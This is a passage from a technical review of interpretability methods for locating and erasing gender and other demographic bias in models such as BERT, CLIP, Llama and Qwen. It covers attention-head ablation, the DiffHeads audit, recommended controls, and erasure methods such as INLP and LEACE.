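The effects on word choice were tiny. When Qwen rewrote InclusiveGender sentences in the feminine, the share of feminine words rose by 0.17 percentage points, or about one word in 600. On GCGender it rose by 0.07 points, while other selection thresholds gave changes between −0.22 and +0.08. Two annotators saw a larger effect, judging that 99% and 94% of the rewritten sentences had the intended gender, compared with 85% and 87% without the mask. The study did not switch off random neurons for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this improvement depended on the choice of neurons.

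### CLIP: a few attention heads near the output

CLIP is a model that matches images with text descriptions. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used a version whose image encoder has 24 layers of 16 attention heads. They had it classify 25,416 photos of people into 42 occupations. It labelled 78% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of the male doctors.

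To find the attention heads responsible, they averaged each head's output over all the photos of an occupation. They then checked how closely this average matched the text for that occupation and the text for a gender, such as "female person". This identified four heads in the last three layers.

They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the predicted occupations are distributed identically for women and men and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. For comparison, they also disabled four random attention heads from the same layers, and repeated this ten times:

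| Mean ablation | Accuracy | Cramér's V, gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four selected attention heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random attention heads, average | 64.16% | 0.381 |

The standard deviation of V across the random sets was only 0.002, so the reduction of 0.019 is large by comparison. The reduction was much larger for doctors, whose V fell from 0.399 to 0.212. The share of female doctors whom CLIP classified correctly rose from 13% to 30%. Yasser and colleagues achieved 87% of the reduction by disabling a single attention head in the final layer.

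However, correct classifications of nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points. CLIP had been classifying some nurses correctly partly because they were women. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the ablation as a diagnostic tool and do not recommend it for debiasing the model.

The comparison with random sets is not quite fair. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one with the lowest V that did not reduce accuracy, using the same photos on which they report the results. Each random set had only one try. A stricter control would run the same search on a shuffled ranking of the attention heads. Still, luck alone probably doesn't explain a reduction of nearly ten standard deviations.

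For age, the same procedure found three attention heads, and disabling them lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222. Among guards, the occupation with the largest age difference, V rose slightly. Age may be more spread out in CLIP than gender, or this way of ranking heads may work badly for age. One of the three heads was the final-layer head from the gender experiment, so the two attributes are not fully separate.

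### Why the depths differ

| Study | Model | Intervention or comparison | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leteno and colleagues | BERT | Activations of models trained on different data | No particular layer |
| Jeoung and Diesner | GPT-2 small | Neuron values copied from another prompt | Embeddings and first layer |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | Response to gendered sentences | Early layers, sometimes the last ones too |
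| Yasser and colleagues | CLIP image encoder | Mean ablation of attention heads | Last three layers for gender, none clearly for age |

Some of these methods are more likely to identify components at certain depths. Swapping a single word favours the lowest layers, where the difference is still concentrated in one place, while the CLIP method favours the highest. The CLIP method treats the final image representation as a sum of contributions from all the attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and appears to replace one contribution with its average without rerunning the layers above. An early attention head that detects gender and passes it to later layers would then seem unimportant, because its influence would be counted as part of those layers' contributions. Yasser and colleagues also looked only at the last four layers, and acknowledge that they may have missed attention heads that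 pass demographic information forward.

*Tracing the Latent Threads* also chose which layers to examine in advance. It searched for neurons linked to race and ethnicity only in the final four layers of three language models, then set these neurons to strongly negative values. This changed some of the biased predictions, but substantial effects remained, possibly because of neurons in the lower layers.

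Even an unrestricted search can find components the model does not need. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) looked for neurons in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 that helped a probe tell stereotypical sentences from anti-stereotypical ones. Disabling them had minimal effect on how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. The search ranked neurons by their usefulness to the probe, and the model does not necessarily use the same ones.

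### DiffHeads

A dispute about one masking method shows how much depends on the controls. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, introduced a method called DiffHeads for language models that answer questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model each question twice, once requesting a direct answer and once telling it to think step by step.
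2. Have another language model label the answers. Refusing to choose a group counts as fair, and choosing one counts as unfair.
3. Score every attention head on the unfair answers and separately on the fair ones.
4. Zero the outputs of the attention heads that are among the top k for unfair answers but not for fair answers.

The score of an attention head is

S = (1/|R|) Σ [(W_O zᵣ) · v]₊²

where the sum runs over the tokens r in the answer and |R| is their number. W_O zᵣ is what the attention head adds to the residual stream at token r, v is a reference direction taken from the answer itself, and []₊ sets negative values to zero. The score is high when the attention head pushes the model in the direction of the answer. DiffHeads then rescales the scores within each layer so that layers are comparable.

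These are the percentages of unfair answers when the models answered directly:

| Model | Dialogue | Original | Random mask | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One turn | 57.9% | 68.1% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two turns | 47.5% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One turn | 31.7% | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two turns | 83.1% | 85.3% | 53.6% |

These are large reductions. Han and colleagues say the masks had little effect on other abilities, but Llama's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 58.8% to 52.1%.

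They also attribute the bias to a small group of attention heads in the late layers. Their evidence is a preliminary test on Qwen that ranked and masked heads only in the final layer, so it could not have found such heads in any other layer. Masking the heads associated with unfair answers changed the unfairness score for direct answers by up to 18 points, while masking those associated with fair answers changed it by at most 2. But the graph shows the absolute size of the change, and the text describes it as an increase, which would mean that masking the supposed sources of bias made the model less fair.

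### The audit

Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, repeated the procedure on the same two models and found a real difference between the two kinds of prompt. Qwen answered unfairly 80% of the time when prompted to answer directly and 22.5% of the time when prompted to reason step by step, and Llama's results were similar.

Alam did not find the late-layer concentration. He calculated the average depth of the attention heads that scored higher on unfair answers, weighted by the size of the difference. The average was layer 11.7 in Qwen and 13.7 in Llama, compared with 13.5 and 15.5 if depth made no difference. Han and colleagues do not fully specify the reference direction v, so Alam tried two versions, one from the attention head's own layer and one from the final layer. Neither produced a late concentration in either model, and with the second, Qwen's profile was indistinguishable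 from an even spread.

However, the test cannot detect differences between whole layers, because it rescales the scores within each layer. If every attention head in the top layer scored twice as high on unfair answers as on fair ones, the rescaled scores would be identical. The profile can only show the depths at which the ranking of attention heads differs between the two sets of answers.

Alam then masked ten attention heads at a time and tested the models on 80 new questions:

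| Model | Reference direction | Unfair before | Unfair after | Unfair to fair | Fair to unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | 0.762 | 0.775 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen | Own layer | 0.762 | 0.873 | 0 | 8 |
| Llama | Own layer | 0.708 | 0.795 | 3 | 11 |
| Llama | Final layer | 0.708 | 0.582 | excluded | excluded |

The last two columns count the answers that changed. In the first three tests, more answers became unfair than became fair. The fourth seemed to reduce unfairness, but 25 of its 80 answers were too garbled or unclear to classify, so Alam excluded it.

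### Layer-matched random sets

For comparison, Alam made ten random sets for each model by replacing every selected attention head with another from the same layer. Without matching the layers, a selected set could differ in effect from a random one just because disabling attention heads does more damage at some depths than at others.

Among the random sets that left enough answers classifiable, the share of unfair answers ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 in Qwen and from 0.60 to 0.89 in Llama. In Qwen, three random sets significantly increased unfairness and two significantly reduced it. So the statement in Alam's abstract that no tested set reduced unfairness applies only to the sets selected by the score.

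Comparing a method with a single random mask is almost meaningless when the spread is this wide. DiffHeads looks especially good next to a random mask that raised Llama's unfairness from 58% to 68%, but another random mask might have lowered it.

This does not fully explain DiffHeads' results. The best random sets reduced unfairness by 10 to 12 percentage points, whereas DiffHeads reports reductions of 21 to 30 points for direct answers. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and possibly masked different numbers of attention heads. Still, random variation alone would probably not produce reductions that large four times.

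Ten random sets are also too few to reach p = 0.05 in a formal test. If the selected set does better than all n random sets, the p-value is 1/(n + 1), the smallest possible. That is 0.09 with ten sets, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets.

### A positive control

An ablation may show no effect because the component is unimportant or because the experiment is too weak to detect anything. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a positive control, in which they apply the same procedure where they expect an effect.

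Alam reversed the selection and masked the attention heads that ranked high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. Since a fair answer is usually a refusal to choose, this should make the models refuse less often. Eight answers changed from fair to unfair in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and none changed the other way in either model. The combined p-value was 0.00003, and the result held when Alam selected the attention heads with the other reference direction.

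The experiment could therefore detect an effect of masking ten attention heads. The control covers only increases in unfairness, but the two random sets that reduced unfairness show that the experiment could also detect decreases.

However, ablating one of the original Qwen sets, which should have contained the attention heads behind unfair answers, also made 8 fair answers unfair. Both sides of the ranking may contain heads that the model needs in order to refuse, so the ranking may not separate the sources of bias from the sources of fairness.

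### What the score responds to

Alam also tested whether DiffHeads' score just reflects answer length, since refusals tend to be longer than direct choices. Alam divided the answers into long and short, ignoring fairness, and scored the attention heads again. In Qwen, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.95, and further checks of the same kind all seemed to confirm that length was the explanation.

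An experiment then ruled out answer length as the explanation. Alam asked the same questions but added instructions to answer in one short sentence or to explain at length. Among the short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score, while the score's correlation with unfairness was still 0.69. Across all the answers, the wording of the prompt explained 64% of the variation.

This still doesn't show that the score measures bias, because in 59 of the 60 short answers, the unfair label matched whether the answer named one of the groups. An attention head that only helps the model write "women" would be hard to distinguish from one that carries a stereotype.

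### Broken output that counts as fair

The excluded Llama test shows how damage can look like an improvement. Unfairness fell from 0.708 to 0.582, the only result in the direction DiffHeads predicts. The 0.582 figure is 32 unfair answers out of 55, and it leaves out another 25 that Alam could not classify. Counting those 25 as "not unfair" would have lowered the figure to 0.40 (32 out of 80) and made the method seem even more successful.

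Leaving out garbled answers does not fully solve the problem, because the remaining answers may not be typical. If a mask mostly garbles answers that would have been unfair, the unfair share of the remaining answers falls even if the mask makes none of them fairer.

Automatic labels can also miss the damage. In an earlier test on Qwen, masking one random set changed 19 of 100 answers from unfair to apparently fair. Fourteen of the 19 had obvious faults such as repeated words ("People from the the north"). When Alam removed all the faulty answers, the effect disappeared.

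Han and colleagues tested the masked models on programming, mathematics and general knowledge, but did not report how many answers to the fairness questions were intelligible. Their labelling model had to label every answer fair or unfair, and it may have labelled a garbled answer as fair if the answer chose neither group. Some of the reduction in unfair answers could therefore come from damage to the models, although nobody has shown this.

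### How the audit differs from the original

Alam's audit differs from the original study in ways that mean the original result could still be right. Alam used 60 questions to select the attention heads, whereas Han and colleagues used 2,516. Alam's questions were new, and a set of rules based mainly on the first 250 characters of each answer replaced the labelling model. The rules agreed with Alam's own labels on 87% of 120 answers, which is not an independent check. Alam also ran the models with weights compressed to 4 bits, which could have changed how individual attention heads behave.

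The score differs too. Alam averaged it over at most the first 64 tokens of an answer and took z to be the attention head's output, although Han and colleagues call it the value vector. Han and colleagues do not say how many attention heads they masked. Alam used k = 20, which left ten heads after the comparison with the fair answers, and a larger mask might have had a larger effect. Alam did not check any of these choices against the original code.

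The scores were very consistent between random halves of the data, so the small number of questions is probably not the main reason the results differ. The missing details are harder to rule out as a reason. Alam's results are evidence against the general claim that this score finds the attention heads responsible for bias, but they don't show what happened in Han and colleagues' experiments.

### Minimum controls for a layer-by-layer ablation

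A study that masks a classifier's layers to find out where it uses gender needs at least these controls:

1. Mask each layer on its own with the same number of weights, as well as cumulatively from the top and from the bottom. The separate masks compare depths, and the two cumulative series can reveal layers that back each other up.
2. Check that the mask is active. Alam had to discard two experiments because software errors had switched the masks off, and the results looked just like a genuine lack of effect.
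3. Compare every mask with at least 19 random masks that remove the same number of weights from each matrix, and report the full range of results. If the selected weights are unusually large, the random ones should be too.
4. Include a positive control. One option is to train a gender shortcut into a single known layer, as *LACUNA* did with personal details, and check that the ablation finds it.
5. Report the false positive and true positive rates for each group, along with the gap and a measure of accuracy on the same test data. For a model that writes text, count unintelligible answers separately.
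6. Choose the masks on one set of people and test them on another, and repeat the whole procedure on several fine-tuned copies of the model.

Most of this takes little compute for a model the size of BERT-base. Nineteen random masks for each of twelve layers in five fine-tuned copies make 1,140 masked models. None needs further training, and each has only 150 transcripts to classify if the test set is like that of Sheng and colleagues.

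## Erasing an attribute inside the network, and its recovery in later layers

Erasure edits the activations passed between parts of a network so that a given class of probes can no longer predict the attribute from them. It leaves every part running, unlike ablation, which switches off a part along with anything else that part does. The simplest form of erasure is projection, which estimates the direction in which the attribute changes the activations and subtracts their component along that direction.

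### Projecting out a direction

Suppose a layer represents each person by two numbers, which average (4, 2) for women and (1, −2) for men. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction of length 1 is g = (0.6, 0.8). Projection measures how far a vector h extends along g and subtracts that much:

h′ = h − (h · g) g

| | h | h · g | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average woman | (4, 2) | 4.0 | (1.6, −1.2) |
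| Average man | (1, −2) | −1.0 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Another woman | (5, 2) | 4.6 | (2.24, −1.68) |

The two averages now coincide, but the third row shows that the projection also moved this woman closer to the average woman, from a distance of 1 to 0.8, because part of the difference between them lay along g. If that difference was evidence of dementia, the classifier has lost some of it.

Projection has the same effect as changing the weights that multiply the vector in a particular way. If the next step adds the two numbers, its weights are (1, 1), and applying them to h′ gives the same result as applying (0.16, −0.12) to h. Both weights change and neither becomes zero, as with the retrained classification head in the earlier two-number example, so no mask could do this. Deeper in the network, many matrices multiply the same vector and the residual stream also carries it to later layers,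 so it is easier to edit the vector itself.

Subtracting the whole component along g can move activations to values the model rarely produces. The midpoint between the two groups is (2.5, 0), but the projection moves both group averages to (1.6, −1.2). *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) instead sets every vector's component along g to the midpoint value, which is 1.5 in this example. In preliminary tests, setting it to zero had left some language models unable to give valid answers. Mean ablation has a similar advantage over zeroing.

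### From the sentence representation inward

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested projection at several depths of BERT. To find the gender directions, they ran pairs of sentences that differed only in gender through the model and computed the main directions in which the activations differed. They then added edits from the top down, keeping the earlier ones each time:

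1. The final sentence representation, which is the classification token's vector after a small extra layer above layer 12.
2. The classification token's vector as it leaves layer 12.
3. The vectors of all the tokens as they leave layer 11.
4. The queries, keys and values of all twelve attention heads in layer 11.

They measured three kinds of bias, including bias strength and uneven ability. Bias strength is based on BERT's judgement of whether one sentence could follow another. For example, it is high if BERT rates a sentence about cooking above one about beer and pool after "My mother came into the house", but does the opposite when "mother" is changed to "father". Uneven ability is how much BERT's judgement of an unrelated next sentence changes when the gender in the first sentence changes. Both are averages over the most biased 10% of cases.

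The third measure applies to a BERT fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "The doctor prepared a pie" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman prepared a pie", so a model that labels this pair a contradiction is relying on a stereotype. The fairness score multiplies the model's accuracy on such pairs by how often it gives the same answer for women and men.

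| Edits as far down as | Bias strength | Uneven ability | Fairness score | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.307 | 0.705 | 0.038 | 88.9% |
| Final sentence representation | 0.308 | 0.597 | 0.123 | 84.6% |
| Layer 12 | 0.288 | 0.532 | 0.137 | 86.8% |
| Layer 11, all tokens | 0.247 | 0.449 | 0.649 | 83.7% |
| Layer 11, attention | 0.194 | 0.368 | 0.412 | 84.8% |

Projection at the final sentence representation barely reduced bias strength, and each step further into the network reduced it more. Each bias figure is the best result from any setting at that level, and the last column gives the accuracy of the model with the best fairness score. There were 2 settings at the first level, 8 at the second and 32 at each of the others, so a small part of the improvement may come from trying more settings.

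The loss of downstream accuracy is clearer in the averages. In models with a softer projection at the top, which subtracts only part of the gender component, average accuracy was 88.5% with the first edit alone and fell to 86.5%, 81.9% and 79.1% as the edits moved inward. In models with a full projection at the top, it fell from 84.6% to 71.9%.

The fairness score may jump at layer 11 more because this is the first level at which the edit covers the words themselves than because of depth. The bias in this task comes from comparing "doctor" with "woman", and by the top of the network the model may already have turned that comparison into a prediction of "contradiction". In that case, the final vector need not contain gender, and removing gender from it would be too late to prevent the bias. The same would be true of any classifier that combines gender with another feature, such as a dementia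 classifier that treats hesitation differently in women and men.

Bias strength and the fairness score were almost unrelated across 76 models, with a rank correlation of 0.04. A bias test on the pre-trained model, like a depth profile, is therefore a poor guide to the fine-tuned model.

### How later layers rebuild an attribute

If an edit removes gender from the classification token at layer 8, attention in layer 9 can copy it back from a word such as "husband". Editing every token prevents this, but the tokens may still encode gender nonlinearly.

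Suppose that after the edit, one number is 0 for every man, 2 for half of the women and −2 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so ordinary training of a linear probe gives this number no weight. But the next feed-forward block can compute its absolute value, which is 2 for every woman and 0 for every man. A linear probe one layer up would then identify gender perfectly.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured such recovery in BERT for linguistic properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, rather than protected attributes. To erase a property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats this on what is left until the probes do no better than guessing the most common answer. They did this at one layer, let the rest of the network run, and trained new probes at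 every later layer.

Erasing part of speech from one of the first seven layers made probes on later layers only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than on the unedited model. Erasing it from a higher layer reduced their accuracy by 17 to 46 points. This is roughly what one would expect if each additional layer gives the model another chance to rebuild the property.

The pattern reversed when the word was masked and BERT had to predict it from context. After erasure at layer 2, probes on later layers were only 33 to 42% accurate, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common part of speech. This is probably because a visible word reveals its own part of speech, so later layers can recompute it as long as they still encode which word it is. Later layers might likewise recover gender more easily in a biography that contains "she" than in a transcript where only the phrasing hints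 at it.

Elazar and colleagues also did not edit BERT's special tokens, including the classification token, so attention may have brought some of the erased information back from those tokens.

### Equal averages

INLP needs many rounds because it searches for the attribute one probe at a time. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) showed that this search is unnecessary by proving that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector.

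The main step of the proof uses the fact that a linear probe's average prediction for a group equals its prediction for the group's average vector. The usual loss functions are convex, so replacing every prediction in a group with the group's average prediction never increases the average loss. If the groups share an average vector, the probe therefore can't do better than giving everyone the same prediction.

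LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the smallest edit of the form "multiply by a matrix and add a constant" that makes the averages equal:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − s(x) d,  where s(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

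d is the difference between the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. s(x) is a linear gender score whose average is exactly 1 higher in one group than in the other, so subtracting s(x) times d closes the gap. Mean projection, a simpler method, also subtracts a multiple of d, but calculates the multiple without Σ. It makes the averages equal too, at the price of a larger change to the data.

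Equal averages do not guarantee equal error rates. In the example with the values 0, 2 and −2, a classifier that flags everyone above 1 would flag half of the women and none of the men.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the classification token's vector from BERT's last layer, with occupation as the task:

| | Accuracy | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
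| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The edit more than halved the true positive rate gap between women and men, but refitting the classifier brought most of it back. The guarantee applies to everyone taken together, so this did not violate it. The gap is measured within one occupation, where the averages for women and men can still differ.

### The erasure method changes the apparent depth

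INLP also damages a lot besides its target. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the part of Elazar and colleagues' work that tests whether BERT uses a property to predict words. They compared erasing the property with removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any edit was 94.1%:

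| Method | Fine-grained part of speech erased | Random directions | Coarse part of speech erased | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 14.6% | 4.9% | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the fine-grained part-of-speech categories, INLP needed 765 projections in a 768-dimensional space. Random projections did even more damage, so the collapse after INLP is not evidence that BERT uses part of speech. Mean projection and LEACE needed 45, and random edits of that size were nearly harmless, so the smaller effects of these two methods are much better evidence that BERT uses it.

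The choice of erasure method also affects which layer seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. A researcher using only one method could easily have concluded that BERT holds part of speech at that layer.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the recovery experiment with the gentler methods. Recovery might well be stronger with those methods, because they leave more information for later layers to use.

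### Scrubbing every layer

If later layers rebuild what an edit removes, a natural response is to erase again after each of them. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing:

1. Run the texts through the embeddings, fit LEACE to the resulting vectors and apply it.
2. Feed the edited vectors into the next layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit to that layer's output and apply it.
4. Repeat up to the last layer.

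The order in which edits are fitted matters because an edit at one layer changes the input to every later layer. Edits fitted separately to the original network may no longer match the activations when all of them are applied.

Applying INLP this often would make a network produce gibberish, but applying LEACE did not. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B, a text-generating model, and its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions at every layer left the error at 0.69. They did not erase gender this way.

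In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) erased gender from the input to each layer of the speech recognition models Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. They trained one probe on the edited input and another on the layer's output to see how much gender information the layer restored. The input probes performed close to chance at every layer. In the early layers, the output probes identified gender almost as well as they did without the edit, so a single transformer layer could largely undo the erasure. A nonlinear probe could still detect gender in the edited input of these layers, which means the erasure had left some gender information for the layer to use.

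Recovery weakened toward the top, and the last two layers restored nothing. Krishnan and colleagues give a plausible reason. Fine-tuning for speech recognition had cleared gender out of most of each recording in the top layers and left it concentrated in the first and last moments, which are often silent. (The steering study also found that a change to the speaker's apparent sex faded before the final layer of Wav2Vec2.)

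The effect on transcription depended on the model. These are the word error rates on two sets of recordings:

| Recordings | Wav2Vec2, original | Scrubbed | HuBERT, original | Scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% | 19.23% | 21.57% |
| LibriSpeech | 2.76% | 2.77% | 2.07% | 2.90% |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect of scrubbing on transcription as slight. This is true of Wav2Vec2, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on LibriSpeech. Without a random edit for comparison, it is hard to say how much of that increase came from removing gender information. The paper also reports only overall error rates, so it is unclear whether scrubbing made transcription any more equal for women and men.

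### Which layers to treat

Erasing at every layer is the cautious choice, but it reduces accuracy the most if the edits are crude. Debiasing studies have recommended quite different sets of layers.

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, recommend debiasing every layer. They fine-tuned five models to make the vectors of words such as "doctor" orthogonal to those of words such as "she" and "he", with a penalty for moving far from the original vectors. They applied this to the first layer, the last layer or every layer. They then measured bias with three SEAT tests, which score how closely different groups of sentences are associated with each gender, with 0 meaning no association.

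Treating all layers usually gave the lowest scores, but the differences in BERT were small. Averaged over its layers, BERT's first SEAT score was 0.44 after treating all layers, 0.52 after treating the first and 0.56 after treating the last. Averaging over all layers also favours a method that trains on all of them. As a control, Kaneko and Bollegala repeated the training with randomly assigned words, and BERT then showed significant bias on one of the three tests, compared with two for the real word lists. The method also seriously damaged two of the other models, lowering RoBERTa's average on a set of language tasks from 80.6 to 68.7 and ALBERT's from 79.2 to 67.5.

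Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, favour the early intermediate layers. They froze BERT's weights and trained switches that could turn off parts of its attention heads, using Kaneko and Bollegala's objective. When the switches controlled whole attention heads, the training turned off mostly those in intermediate layers. They then applied the original fine-tuning method to layers 1 to 4, counting from 0. The stereotype score in the table is the percentage of cases in which BERT prefers a stereotypical sentence, so 50 is ideal:

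| Layers treated | Unit | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 | Stereotype score | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 62.8 | 79.3 |
| All | Word | 1.02 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 61.5 | 78.7 |
| All | Sentence | 0.98 | −0.34 | −0.29 | 56.9 | 75.2 |
| Last | Word | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 60.9 | 78.6 |
| Last | Sentence | 0.39 | −0.89 | −0.11 | 61.6 | 78.7 |
| 1 to 4 | Word | 1.03 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 58.5 | 77.7 |
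| 1 to 4 | Sentence | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 53.5 | 74.7 |

Treating layers 1 to 4 gave the best stereotype scores, but two of the three SEAT scores were worse than in the untreated model. The stereotype score is a doubtful way to settle this disagreement because, as Dawkins and colleagues point out, it has no gender-swapped control, so a model may prefer a sentence for reasons unrelated to the stereotype.

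The two studies also got different results from the same treatment. Word-level training on all layers lowered BERT's SEAT-6 score to 0.68 in Kaneko and Bollegala's experiment, but only to 1.02 in Joniak and Aizawa's. Joniak and Aizawa attribute such differences to the random seed. If the seed matters that much, neither experiment is enough to determine which layers are best.

A third recommendation comes from work on text-generating models. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) built LEACE into the feed-forward weights of 9 to 12 layers of Llama models, starting two thirds of the way up. They tried to remove stereotypes while keeping factual gender, so that the model would still continue a sentence about a king with "he". In Llama 2 7B, the influence of stereotypes on pronoun choice fell by 45%, from 0.234 to 0.128, but the influence of factual gender also fell by 40%,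 from 0.311 to 0.187, so the separation mostly failed by this measure.

Karvonen and Marks provide the strongest evidence on actual decisions. They asked language models to screen job applicants and found that adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, led the models to favour Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Instructions not to discriminate did not prevent this. Moving the race and gender components to the midpoint at each layer reduced the differences to under 1 point in most cases and to no more than 2.5 points in any case. General knowledge scores fell by less than 0.5% in two of the models and by 1 to 3.7% in the Gemma-3 models. The experiment shows that editing every layer can work, but it does not show how many layers needed editing.

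### When the attribute is linked to the label

Erasing an attribute across a whole population has a side effect when the condition is more common in one group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the task and the attribute are associated, an edit that makes the group averages equal overall either leaves them unequal within at least one task label or destroys the linear signal for the task.

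The dementia data make this concrete. At α = 3, 75% of the women and 25% of the men have dementia. Suppose dementia raises the average score by D in both groups, and healthy women and men average m_w and m_m. LEACE makes the overall averages equal:

m_w + 0.75D = m_m + 0.25D,  so m_w = m_m − 0.5D

Healthy women now score lower than healthy men by half the effect of dementia (0.5D). A classifier that used to flag too many healthy women could now flag too many healthy men. With DementiaBank's natural proportions, 69% and 62%, the shift is only about 0.07D.

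TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, makes the averages equal separately among people with the condition and people without it. This is closer to equalized odds but requires both labels for everyone in the fitting data. They tested it on chest X-rays, trying to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. TC-LEACE recovered most of the task performance lost with LEACE. It did not clearly hide the tube better than LEACE on new patients, since the target was only to stay within a set margin of LEACE.

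A simpler way to address the false positive rate gap would be to fit the edit only on healthy speakers, as Sheng and colleagues did for their gender training.

### Shared directions, nonlinear probes and small samples

No choice of fitting data helps if the task and the attribute lie along the same direction. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built small networks in which two features, A and B, occupied opposite ends of one axis. LEACE reduced the AUC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502, which is chance, but more than doubled the error in reporting A.

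Training only the output stage to stop predicting B did not harm A, but it only hid B. Resetting a single number, the bias of B's output, brought B's average AUC back up from 0.505 to 0.815.

Removing nonlinear traces is harder still. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no edit could block every nonlinear probe without damaging the data, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Methods that block many such probes have since improved. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) lets the user choose how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer makes the attribute harder to recover but preserves less of the other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports results for a newer method on biographies. On representations from a DeepSeek model, this method reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about 57%, where chance is about 56%. It kept occupation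 accuracy at 76%, compared with 50 to 70% for an earlier nonlinear method. A stronger classifier might still recover some information about gender.

Even the linear guarantee covers only the data used to fit the edit. Karvonen and Marks found their directions in short synthetic texts and were lucky that the edits still worked on real CVs. Dobrzeniecka et al. warn that mean projection is sensitive to outliers, because a few extreme vectors can shift a group's average. He et al. show that the squared gap left between the groups on new data grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. For BERT-base and all 290 DementiaBank speakers, that ratio is 768/290, or about 2.6, and with only the 98 healthy speakers it is 7.8. LEACE would still make the group averages exactly equal for those speakers, but probably not for new ones.
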